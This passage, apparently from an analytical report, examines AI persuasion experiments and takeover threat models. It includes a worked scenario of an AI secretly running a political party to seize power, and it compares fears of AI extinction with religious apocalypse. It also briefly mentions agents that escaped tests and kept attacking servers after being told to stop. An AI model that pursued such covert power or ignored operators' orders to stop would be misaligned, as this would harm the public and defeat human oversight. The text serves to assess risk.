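| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI changed opinions by about 13 points on average. The lead in the last row is measured against only the AI in the coaching experiment, which did slightly better than that average. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

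Most of the advantage seems to come from how fast AI writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and the total number predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at telling when their partner was making things up.

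The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

These effects were much weaker months later. In a follow-up five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

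The results count against the view that people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. They do not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI as Normal Technology* had already criticised a test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. The debaters also had no AI to help them and could not paste in prepared text, so they were not the well-equipped people the prediction is about. In an earlier experiment that came closer to testing the prediction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid humans at misleading people in a quiz, which affected how much the quiz takers earned. But the quiz takers were tricked into wrong answers, which is different from knowingly agreeing to something harmful.

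Hackenburg and colleagues list other limits. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers, and the team did not test politicians, negotiators or salespeople. In ordinary life, few people would spend 14 minutes letting a stranger argue with them about policy. A friend, or someone arguing in person, might do better than any persuader tested. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI could talk a guard into opening a door, or a general into disobeying an order.

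An AI could make up for some of this by talking to many people at once. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. If enough people were willing to listen, 10,000 copies of a model could hold that many in a quarter of an hour. An AI that needed only a few dozen helpers might find them this way even if it failed to persuade nearly everyone. If it needed lasting support from millions, it would have to keep talking to them, because the effect of one conversation fades.

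### Checking a scenario step by step

These arguments suggest a way to check any story in which a clever AI gains power:

1. Write down each step the AI would have to complete, along with the money, access and allies it has at the start.
2. Mark whether the step mainly needs thought, time, matter or human consent. Matter includes equipment and materials, and consent includes agreement that the AI gets by deception.
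3. Estimate how long each step would take if the thinking were instantaneous.
4. Find the slowest step, and ask who could notice or stop the AI while it was waiting.

Suppose an AI wants to rule a democracy by secretly running a political party, and the next election is four years away. The times below are invented.

| Step | Mainly needs | Human team finishes | AI finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the campaign | Thought | Month 6 | Day 1 |
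| Raise money | Consent | Month 12 | Month 4 |
| Recruit 300 candidates | Consent | Month 24 | Month 12 |
| Open offices and print leaflets | Matter | Month 30 | Month 16 |
| Win the election | Time and consent | Month 48 | Month 48 |
| Gain the obedience of the police and army | Consent | Month 60 | Month 57 |

The AI is ready 14 months earlier than the human team, but it takes office on the same day because it cannot bring the election forward. Its speed saves three months out of 60. Persuading voters early would not help it much either if the effect faded as quickly as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. Any of the 300 candidates might ask who was really paying for the campaign, and the police and army could refuse the AI's orders after it had won.

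The check only covers the route someone has written down. The same AI might do better by advising a president who is already in office. It would not need a party, and the police and army would already obey the president. The slowest step would be gaining the president's trust, which could take years of good advice but would not require the consent of millions of voters. A sceptic should therefore apply the check to the quickest route anyone can suggest, and someone who is worried should state how much trust and access the AI has at the start. A story that begins with the president following all of the AI's advice assumes that most of the slow steps have already happened.

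## Comparing fears of AI with religious apocalypse point by point

Most stories of AI taking power depend on systems nobody has built, so sceptics often focus on the people who predict a takeover and call their fear religious. Scholars had been comparing AI with religion for decades before the September 2026 dispute. Most of this work is about people who look forward to superintelligence, but critics often use it against people who fear it.

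### What the scholars studied

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced Western enthusiasm for invention from medieval monks to the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. He argued that two religious beliefs had driven it: that the apocalypse was near, and that knowledge would help people recover what humanity lost in Eden. *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes him saying he meant this "literally and historically". In his view, technology and religion had developed together, and engineers were still pursuing religious ends. Noble gave a chapter each to atomic weapons, space exploration, AI and genetic engineering. The AI chapter, "The Immortal Mind", describes researchers who saw intelligence without a body as a step towards living for ever.

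Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that Noble may have reversed cause and effect. In this account, people wanted better tools anyway, and in a Christian culture they defended them in Christian terms, partly to avoid suspicion of worldliness or magic. If so, religious language is better evidence of what an audience would accept than of what the engineers believed.

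Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, made a narrower comparison between early Jewish and Christian apocalypses and popular science books, mainly those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He found three elements in both: alienation from the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the trouble with the present world is that human minds learn slowly and human bodies die. The new world is made of computation, and people enter it by uploading (copying their minds into machines). Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that the timetables are similar. In Christian teaching, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the Earth's final destruction, and in the AI version, technology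 produces an earthly paradise before it eliminates biological life.

The sociologist James Hughes wrote a chapter on "millennial tendencies" for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Cirkovic. Hughes examines what can go wrong in the thinking of people who warn of catastrophe, as Bostrom himself does. He covers Buddhism, Islam and Marxism as well as Christianity, and sorts believers by what they think people can do. Premillennialists expect the world to get worse until God intervenes. Postmillennialists think people must first build the better world themselves, and amillennialists think it has already begun.

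Hughes then describes four errors people make when thinking about catastrophic risks: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism, and what he calls messianism, the belief that one person or group has a unique part to play in saving the world. He does not try to judge the evidence for any forecast, and he accepts that a gloomy assessment may be realistic. He writes that fear during the Cuban missile crisis was "entirely warranted".

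Beth Singler's fieldwork comes closest to the fear of extinction. She attended a two-day conference of transhumanists, who want technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and read discussions on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. She used the conference as an example of hope and the forum as an example of despair, and Geraci and Robinson summarise her as arguing that anxiety lies behind both. When she told people at the conference that their search for an ultimate rule of ethics sounded like talk about God, they firmly denied it. *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) later suggested that AI itself could be seen as a "millenarian project", because a machine with human-level general intelligence always seems to be in the future.

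### The hope of salvation and the fear of extinction

Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045. Hughes reports that some people call it the "Techno-rapture", because those who adopt the technology early would live long enough to upload their minds, while everyone else might be left behind. Moravec writes that machines may routinely consume people who stay too long on Earth, for their space, materials and energy. CTNS quotes the theologian William Grassie, who called this movement "a kind of secular religion".

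People who fear extinction expect no such reward, so their forecast is not millenarian, or "millennial" in Hughes's term. He notes that few religions have taught an end with nothing after it. Even the Norse Ragnarok, the most depressing religious account he knows, ends with a new earth and sun, where a few surviving gods and humans live in peace. Hughes thinks the idea that nothing follows the end became popular only in more secular times. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan bases a larger argument on the same difference between apocalypse and extinction.

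Critics still have a good reason to treat the hope and the fear together, because both often come from the same circles and rest on the same forecast. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in 2000 that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology could destroy humanity because their products might copy themselves, and called for a voluntary halt. Hughes writes that Joy and Kurzweil agreed about which technologies were coming and when, and disagreed only about the outcome. In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil issued a joint statement condemning the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, which they thought could help someone make a weapon. A year later, American government scientists had used the genome to develop a vaccine.

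Yudkowsky combines the two. His research institute was once called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, the philosopher Émile Torres quotes him as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity to get "god-like things" that cared about one another and were having fun, if this were the only way to get them and it were reliable. Yudkowsky added that nobody faces this choice now. On a view like his, superintelligence leads either to something wonderful or to everyone's death, which resembles a Last Judgement passed on the whole species at once.

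This is the best case for the resemblance, but it fits only some of the people who are worried about AI. Hinton came to his fears after decades of work on neural networks. Steven Croft, the former bishop, already has a traditional Christian eschatology and doesn't need AI to provide one. Neither man's warning depends on uploading or on a paradise run by machines.

### The features side by side

A fair comparison needs a list of features chosen before looking at the fear of AI. It also needs controls, so the table includes nuclear war and climate change, two fears of catastrophe that few people would dismiss as religion. The table also includes premillennial Christianity, which should fit every row if the list is sound.

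| Feature | Premillennial Christianity | Hope of salvation through AI | Fear of extinction by AI | Fear of nuclear war | Fear of climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Total scope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Superhuman power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prophets | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Chosen group | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
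| Moral demands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perfected world afterwards | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Revised dates | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

These marks are judgements, and a reader can check them against what people have written.

**Imminent end.** Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, and Hubinger of the next ten years. Hubinger also gave a probability, which prophets rarely do. William Miller, the American lay preacher who expected Christ to return in the 1840s, did not give one. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe, has stood at two minutes to midnight or closer since 2018. Climate scientists mostly describe harm that grows gradually, though campaigners have turned some of their targets into deadlines.

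**Total scope.** Yudkowsky and Soares put "Everyone Dies" in the title of their book. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists asked in a manifesto whether people would "put an end to the human race" or give up war. Climate scientists expect worldwide and partly irreversible damage but seldom predict human extinction, though one protest movement calls itself Extinction Rebellion.

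**Superhuman power.** This is the only row in which the fear of AI differs from the fear of nuclear war. A superintelligence would act on its own aims, whereas a warhead or a warmer atmosphere has none. It would still differ from the god of a religious apocalypse, because people would have built it and, in Yudkowsky and Soares's account, it would not care who had behaved well.

**Prophets.** Every modern column has famous people who issue warnings, and the *New York Times* essay that linked Coxon to Greta Thunberg was right about that much. But none of them claims a revelation, and they point to evidence and arguments that others can examine, so "partly" seems the fairest mark.

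**Chosen group.** Early adopters are saved in the hopeful story, but in the fearful one everyone dies, including those who built the machine and those who gave the warning. The messianism Hughes describes does fit some of the companies. Anthropic has long justified its work by saying that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among those leading its development.

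**Moral demands.** Anyone who gives a warning wants people to do something, so we learn very little from this row. The specific demands are more informative. Premillennialists generally believe that nobody can change the date or outcome of the end, and try to save as many souls as they can beforehand. People who fear AI want to prevent the end. Hughes counts dismissing politics as a symptom of unhealthy millennialism, and campaigners for AI treaties and laws do not have this symptom.

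He also warns that people who find politics too slow may come to accept authoritarian leaders and violence. Some readers saw this in Yudkowsky's 2023 article for TIME, which said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. But Yudkowsky was proposing that governments enforce an international agreement, which is closer to how states try to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons than to a religious uprising.

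**Perfected world afterwards.** No perfected world follows extinction. Many people who fear AI think a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, but that would happen instead of the disaster. Climate campaigners likewise promise a cleaner and fairer society if the world acts in time. A critic who counted such promises would have to change "no" to "partly" in both columns.

**Revised dates.** When Christ did not appear, Miller's followers moved the date. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the singularity, projected in 1993 that it would come within 30 years, which have now passed. AI 2027 publishes new estimates as results come in. Nuclear forecasts have a similar history. In 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, and the hands of the Doomsday Clock have moved backwards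 as well as forwards. Forecasters may revise a date to explain away a failure or to take account of new evidence. The Korea Daily reports Croft's remark that AI companies have had to keep changing their timelines because progress was faster than they expected, whereas Miller's followers changed theirs because the predicted event did not happen.

The hope of salvation matches premillennial Christianity in almost every row, as one would expect from Geraci's work. The fear of extinction matches it in five rows and partly in a sixth, but the fear of nuclear war also matches it in four and partly in a fifth. Most of what AI fears have in common with religion is therefore common to warnings of disaster in general.

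Hughes uses the year 2000 bug as another control. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that power plants and air traffic systems would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. Some Christians saw this as a sign of the end times, and some secular people bought generators, guns and food. Hundreds of thousands of engineers rewrote the software, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. People still argue about how much of that work was necessary, but the programs did contain the faulty dates.

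### Choosing only the features that fit

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) identifies six stages in millenarian stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. It then finds all six in what it calls the "doomer" view of AI. But its prophecy, that AI will free us from our mortal bodies, and its utopia, a digital world in which we live for ever, both come from AI optimists. For someone who expects extinction, the story ends at the fourth stage, with no rescue or utopia.

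The pattern is also loose enough to describe many disaster films: things are bad, somebody gives a warning, there is a crisis, help arrives and all is well. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. A pattern that fits such a story cannot show that the fear of AI is especially religious. Thelot nevertheless concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties.

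*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, is more careful because it uses climate change as a control. It argues that forecasts of disaster from AI are more like evangelical prophecies than like climate science. Both predict a sudden break with history, while climate scientists extrapolate from causes already at work. Climate scientists' predictions have also done well. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming, and 10 were close to the amount observed.

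That is a real difference between climate change and AI, and the table leaves it out. But it separates gradual dangers from sudden ones rather than science from religion. A nuclear war would also be a sudden break with history, and nobody has a record of successful predictions about one.

The essay's evidence on AI has two further problems. Its examples of failed promises, such as a Japanese project that spent $850 million and ended in disappointment in 1992, show that researchers expected AI to improve sooner than it did, but they are weaker evidence of what a capable system would do. To show the religious influence on AI researchers, the essay quotes Geraci's description of people who hope to upload their minds, but the forecast at issue is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century.

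Critics also often cite Roko's basilisk. In 2010 a LessWrong member, Roko, imagined a future superintelligence that would punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it, perhaps by tormenting copies of their minds for ever. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea and said it had psychologically harmed some readers. The idea has counterparts to a judge, a commandment and a hell, as some forum members noticed. But the main arguments that AI could cause human extinction do not rely on it, so a critic who begins with the basilisk has picked the part of the discussion that looks most like religion.

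### How critics use the charge

The most widely read polemic is *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. He wrote that concern about AI risk had developed into a cult in the San Francisco area and had the marks of a "millenarian apocalypse cult". He also complained that those who warned of extinction offered no testable hypothesis. This second complaint is about their argument, so its strength doesn't depend on whether they form a cult.

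The charge of being a cult is largely about how people behave. Its supporters can point to LessWrong, which has a private vocabulary and a founder whom many members admire. They can also point to effective altruism, a related movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and invites people to pledge a tenth of their income, as tithing churches do. These features might explain why some people find the belief attractive, or why a group is slow to hear criticism, but they are not evidence about whether an AI agent will keep attacking a server after its operators tell it to stop.

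AI enthusiasts have habits of this kind too. taz's *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird* (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had employees chant "Feel the AGI!". It also mentions a "Church of AI" that promises a union of people and machines. In October 2023, Andreessen followed his essay with a manifesto that listed "patron saints" of techno-optimism. It called it a form of murder when people die because AI that could have saved them was held back. If religious language were enough to discredit a position, it would discredit Andreessen's as well.

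The German essay also says that most of the talk of doom is marketing that makes AI sound powerful enough to be worth enormous investments. Critics often make this charge together with the charge of religious belief, but the two imply different motives, since someone marketing AI need not believe the warnings and a believer may give them even when doing so does him great harm. Either could be true of a particular speaker, and finding out would require looking at what that person has to gain. Coxon gave up his job before he spoke out, so marketing is an unlikely motive in his case.

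Torres makes a different accusation. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the label "TESCREALism" for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and the hope for a singularity. The Truthdig essay says Silicon Valley has come to believe that digital beings will inevitably replace biological ones. It cites Musk's remark that humanity looks like a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer). Many also think this replacement would be good, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who says we should embrace and prepare for succession by AI.

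Torres reaches the opposite conclusion from Andreessen. Torres thinks this faith may get everyone killed, because people who hold it run the companies trying to build superintelligence, and compares the danger to an asteroid heading for Earth. So the best-known critic of Silicon Valley's eschatology shares a version of the fear that other critics call eschatological. The essay is persuasive about the men it quotes, but much less so when Torres claims that just about everyone in the Valley agrees with them, since a dozen quotations cannot show what thousands of engineers believe.

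Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, openly uses Christian prophecy against those who want to restrain AI. In lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, recordings of which reached the press, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wanted to stop science, and gave Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. He fears that such a figure would win power by constantly talking about catastrophe and promising safety, leading to a world government nobody could escape.

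This argument raises a serious political worry, since an authority strong enough to stop anyone anywhere from building a dangerous AI would need a great deal of power over everyone. A person can share that worry without having an opinion about the Antichrist. But Thiel's lectures make it hard to argue that only one side thinks about AI in religious terms, because he takes his framework directly from the Bible and concludes that people should worry more about those who would slow AI down.

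### The debate between Singler and Croft

In the debate that The Korea Daily reported at the end of November 2026, Singler asked why people keep describing the future of AI as either salvation or annihilation. She pointed out that the stories seldom end with destruction, and that a new order often follows. She also thinks people who talk this way treat AI as a being that decides human destiny rather than as a tool. In her earlier research, she found that prophecies of doom were moral criticisms of the way people were living as well as predictions. A story about a machine that destroys its makers can also be a warning about how we build and use technology.

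Her question matters in practice because many of the outcomes experts discuss lie between the two extremes. People might slowly hand their institutions over to AI, or an attacker might use it to start a pandemic that kills one person in a hundred. Neither outcome fits a story about paradise or the end of the world, and officials who hear only those two stories may not prepare for either outcome.

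Drawing on his work on AI in the House of Lords, Croft said that political leaders had failed for a decade to take the warnings seriously, and that frequent changes of government and prime minister had made it hard to keep Parliament's attention. Meanwhile, he said, AI had spread through warfare, health care and education faster than public discussion of it. For these reasons, he argued that nobody should dismiss the risks because of the language people use to describe them.

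Most of Croft's examples are changes that are already happening. They give good reasons to regulate AI in hospitals, schools and armies, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

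## Deciding what a religious resemblance shows about a forecast

Even a perfect match between the fear of AI and religious apocalypse would not show that the fear was mistaken. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because later measurements support it. Rejecting it because of the daydream would be the genetic fallacy, and so is rejecting the fear of AI only because it has Christian roots or developed on an internet forum. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* avoids this mistake. It describes the odder habits of Yudkowsky's circle, including his 122-chapter Harry Potter story, without treating them as a reason to dismiss him.

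Still, the origin of a belief sometimes matters. Suppose a thermometer's needle has rusted in place at 30 degrees. The room may be at 30 degrees, but the reading is no reason to think so, because it would be the same in a cold room. Sceptics have a better argument of this kind. If people tend to believe the end is approaching whatever the evidence, their belief is weak evidence that it is. This doesn't make the forecast false or weaken the evidence from test results and incident reports. It only reduces how much anyone should infer from the forecasters' worry.

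Polls give the argument some support. Torres (2017) cites a 2010 Pew survey in which 41 per cent of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. In a 2012 poll, 83 per cent of Muslims in Afghanistan and 68 per cent in Turkey expected the Mahdi, the messiah of the end times, to come within their lifetimes. Many people can expect the world to end soon without the kind of evidence a forecaster needs.

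But Torres also points out that Christian and Islamic doctrine rule out human extinction, because they teach that souls are immortal and that humanity ends up divided between heaven and hell. A 2009 survey by Bruce Tonn found that Christians overwhelmingly did not believe humans would become extinct. The polls therefore show a tendency to expect a judgement in which people survive, and someone brought up with that belief might find extinction harder to accept.

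### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a resemblance should change an estimate. If *T* means that the forecast is true, *F* that it is false and *R* that it resembles religious apocalypse, then:

P(T given R) = P(T) × P(R given T) ÷ [P(T) × P(R given T) + P(F) × P(R given F)]

Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at 10 per cent before considering the religious resemblance. That is like picking one forecast at random from 1,000, of which 100 are true and 900 false. The resemblance matters only if it is more common among the false forecasts than among the true ones.

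| Share of forecasts that resemble apocalypse | True ones that do | False ones that do | Chance that a forecast with the resemblance is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of true, 95% of false | 90 | 855 | 90 ÷ 945 = 9.5% |
| 30% of true, 90% of false | 30 | 810 | 30 ÷ 840 = 3.6% |

The top row seems closer to the truth for most of the features that critics mention. A true forecast of extinction would have to be total in scope. People would be unlikely to publicise it unless the danger seemed fairly near, and they would demand action. An astronomer who found a large asteroid heading for Earth would sound much like a prophet. For the bottom row to be right, seven in ten true forecasts of extinction would have to sound nothing like an apocalypse, which is hard to imagine. The fear of nuclear war also shares most of these features, as the last section showed.

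The bottom row is more plausible for narrower features, such as a chosen group or a perfected world afterwards, which a true forecast has no particular reason to include. However, the fear of extinction by AI mostly lacks these features. Of the 1,000 forecasts, 70 true ones and 90 false ones would lack them, so a critic who uses these numbers has to accept that their absence raises the chance from 10 per cent to 44. Few people would raise it that much because a forecast promises no paradise, which suggests that a threefold difference is too large. If false forecasts have the resemblance 25 per cent more often than true ones, finding it lowers the chance from 10 per cent to about 8, which seems defensible.

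The sceptic can gain more by asking where the 10 per cent came from. Someone who took it from Hubinger or Hinton is relying on testimony. Suppose a reader who had heard no warnings would put the risk at 1 per cent, and that experts would warn of the danger 90 per cent of the time if it were real. If they would warn only 10 per cent of the time when it was not real, their warnings should raise the reader's estimate to 8.3 per cent. If they would warn 80 per cent of the time even when it was not real, the estimate should rise only to 1.1 per cent.

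Discrediting the experts therefore takes the estimate almost back to where it started. To go below 1 per cent, the reader would need some other reason to think AI safe. A reader who has already ignored the experts because they sound religious cannot fairly cut the remaining estimate again for the same reason.

### The record of failed doomsdays

Failed religious prophecies are a poor guide to forecasts that start from technology, because their dates came from scripture and revelation. A sceptic could cite them as evidence that such warnings are unreliable. Conway Hall, the home of a London ethical society, lists religious dates that passed without incident. Charles Taze Russell, who founded the movement that became the Jehovah's Witnesses, named 1874, and later members named 1914, 1925, 1941 and 1975. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, named 1890.

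Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium offers a better comparison, because it covers only fears that technology would destroy civilisation. He finds no popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s, intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. The fear spread after the First World War. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would be the main cause. European civilisation survived the bombing. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets.

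He thinks later fears have followed a pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if taken to an extreme, such as covering the whole Earth with radioactive cobalt. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the qualifications. The public waits 20 or 30 years and loses interest. The most careful thinkers speak only of possible scenarios, so events never prove them wrong. In his view, each of these fears depends on an unjustified leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

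*On AI Doom*, a Substack essay, replies that this history contains few real precedents. It dates scientifically serious fears of human extinction to the invention of nuclear weapons and finds that almost none of the alarms since then qualify.

| Fear | What people feared | Who took it seriously | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air war, 1918–1939 | End of civilisation | Many statesmen and writers | Bombers destroyed cities, but civilisation survived |
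| Nuclear war, from 1945 | End of civilisation or extinction | Many experts | No nuclear war so far |
| Overpopulation, from 1968 | Mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s | Some scientists and much of the public | Food became more abundant |
| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms), 1974 | Dangerous organisms, but not extinction | Biologists | Scientists paused the work, then resumed it in 1975 under safety rules |
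| Year 2000 bug | Collapse of essential systems | Engineers and the public, to different degrees | Engineers repaired the software |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2000s | A black hole that would destroy the Earth | Mostly the public | The machine ran safely |
| Climate change | Extinction, in the most extreme version | Activists, but few experts | Warming continues, without extinction |

The two essays disagree less than they seem to. Landau-Taylor counts popular fears about civilisation, and *On AI Doom* counts expert fears of human extinction. The warnings from Hubinger and Hinton fit the second group better, since they come from specialists and concern everyone's death. But the only other case in that group is nuclear war, and one case is too few to calculate a failure rate.

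Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from few cases, shows how much depends on this choice:

chance that the next warning is right = (past warnings that were right + 1) ÷ (past warnings + 2)

The rule gives 1 in 3 if nuclear war is the only past case, 1 in 9 if all seven fears in the table count, and about 1 in 100 if the cases are 100 failed dates from religion and technology combined. None of these is a serious estimate of the danger from AI. They differ only because of which past fears someone chose to count.

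Landau-Taylor's list is also a weak sample because some of the disasters may have failed to arrive because people acted on the warnings. He writes that rich countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. *On AI Doom* likewise credits diplomats with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

The list also leaves out warnings that came true. Specialists in infectious disease had said for decades that the world was unprepared for a pandemic. According to *On AI Doom*, the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks in 2019 and would have needed about 3.5 billion in a respiratory outbreak. The managers of the national stockpile asked Congress for $1 billion, mostly for anthrax and smallpox vaccines, and got $700 million. Nobody calls the pandemic warnings apocalyptic, because Covid-19 was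 never likely to end civilisation, but a list of failures alone cannot show how often warnings of unfamiliar disasters fail.

Landau-Taylor does not claim that the pattern refutes the fear of AI. He accepts that technology's destructive power grows over time and recommends judging each forecast on its technical merits. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* takes a similar view. It recalls childhood drills for hiding from Soviet missiles under a school desk, and is sceptical because of decades of such warnings, but it doesn't treat them as grounds for dismissing this one. It asks the scientists to be much more specific about what they fear.

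### What survivors can observe

The record has a further problem with forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to add one that came true to it. Any list that people can read therefore contains only failures.

Imagine 1,000 planets, each of which receives five warnings of extinction over its history. If each warning has a 50 per cent chance of being right, about 31 planets survive all five. If each has a 1 per cent chance, about 951 survive. Historians on every surviving planet record five false alarms, so they cannot tell from that record alone whether each warning had a 50 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of being right.

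A sceptic can answer that far more people survive when the danger is low, so being alive is itself some evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every shot missed. He could not have lived to see any other result, but he would still be right to suspect that the squad never meant to kill him. If this reasoning applies to humanity, the run of false alarms counts in favour of safety. Philosophers still disagree about whether it applies, so the survivor problem weakens the record as evidence for the sceptic but does not make it worthless.

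The problem applies only to forecasts of extinction. If Baldwin had been right about European civilisation, or the population alarmists about famine, many people would have survived to confirm it, so those failures count against the forecasters in the ordinary way.

Near misses are informative too, because survivors can observe them. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Suppose there had been five such incidents in the Cold War, each with a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. The chance of avoiding nuclear war in all five would have been 59 per cent, so avoiding it would be compatible with an unacceptable risk. If there had been no such incidents in 40 years, people would have had better reason to feel safe.

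Smaller disasters can help in the same way. If AI agents often escape from tests, engineers can count the escapes and find out which safeguards stopped them from going further. This year's break-ins came close to being serious cyberattacks but nowhere near causing extinction, because those agents would still have had to overcome many obstacles to gain any power over human survival.

### Moynihan on separating religion from the risk

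In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Thomas Moynihan, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts that religious ideas have shaped the debate but denies that this makes the danger unreal. He draws on an older dispute, in which the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was Christian eschatology in secular form and therefore illegitimate. Moynihan calls this "genealogical undermining", which means attacking an idea's rational standing through its origins.

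Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress was not taken from religion. In his account, the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, and people gradually came to feel that they made their own history through discoveries and inventions. But Christianity had taught them to expect an answer to every question, including what history was for. When they stopped believing the Christian answer, they stretched the reasonable idea of progress to provide another, which was more than it could do.

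Moynihan thinks the same may be happening to existential risk. He regards the idea of extinction itself as distinctly modern rather than inherited. He argued in a 2020 book that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction leaves a universe with no moral beings in it. He now concedes that he stretched the idea too far at the end of the book, where he speculated about the final triumph of intellect over nature.

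Moynihan finds the religious inheritance mainly in what people expect if AI goes well. Some of them seem to think that a superintelligence with the right aims would settle every human disagreement, and that its answer should spread through the universe forever. This resembles the Christian hope of a thousand years of happiness after history ends. Moynihan objects that values need continual correction, so nobody should make today's values permanent. He also worries that people who think a perfect future is within reach may act rashly to secure it.

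Moynihan also finds an older parallel in late medieval theology. Theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a God with unlimited power, and distinguished what God could do from what God had chosen to do. Moynihan compares this with the difference between a superintelligence that might do anything and one that respects human interests. The likeness is striking but is weak evidence that ideas about superintelligence came from theology, because anyone who thinks carefully about an agent with almost unlimited power will soon ask what restrains it, even if they have never heard of Ockham.

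His approach suggests asking whether a claim about AI would still be credible if nobody had ever heard of Judgement Day. The claim that an agent might break out of a test and attack another company would be, because this has happened. It would seem less credible that superintelligence must bring either paradise or death, since that claim leaves out the outcomes in between. In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, Hughes similarly hopes that awareness of religious habits of thought will help people separate a sound assessment of risk from the cultural assumptions attached to it.

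### Whether the fear makes checkable predictions

If people would hold a belief whatever happened, their holding it is no evidence that it is true. Believers can show that theirs is different by stating in advance what they expect and then checking. The AI Futures Project has done part of this. Its takeover scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives dates and figures for the early stages. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares those for 2025 with events.

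For each quantity, the group asked how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario. A score of 1 meant progress was on schedule, and 0.5 meant it was half as fast. Overall, the group put the pace at about 65 per cent of what it had predicted, and in July 2026 it revised this to "more like 75%". At 65 per cent, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months, and at 75 per cent it takes 16.

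| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
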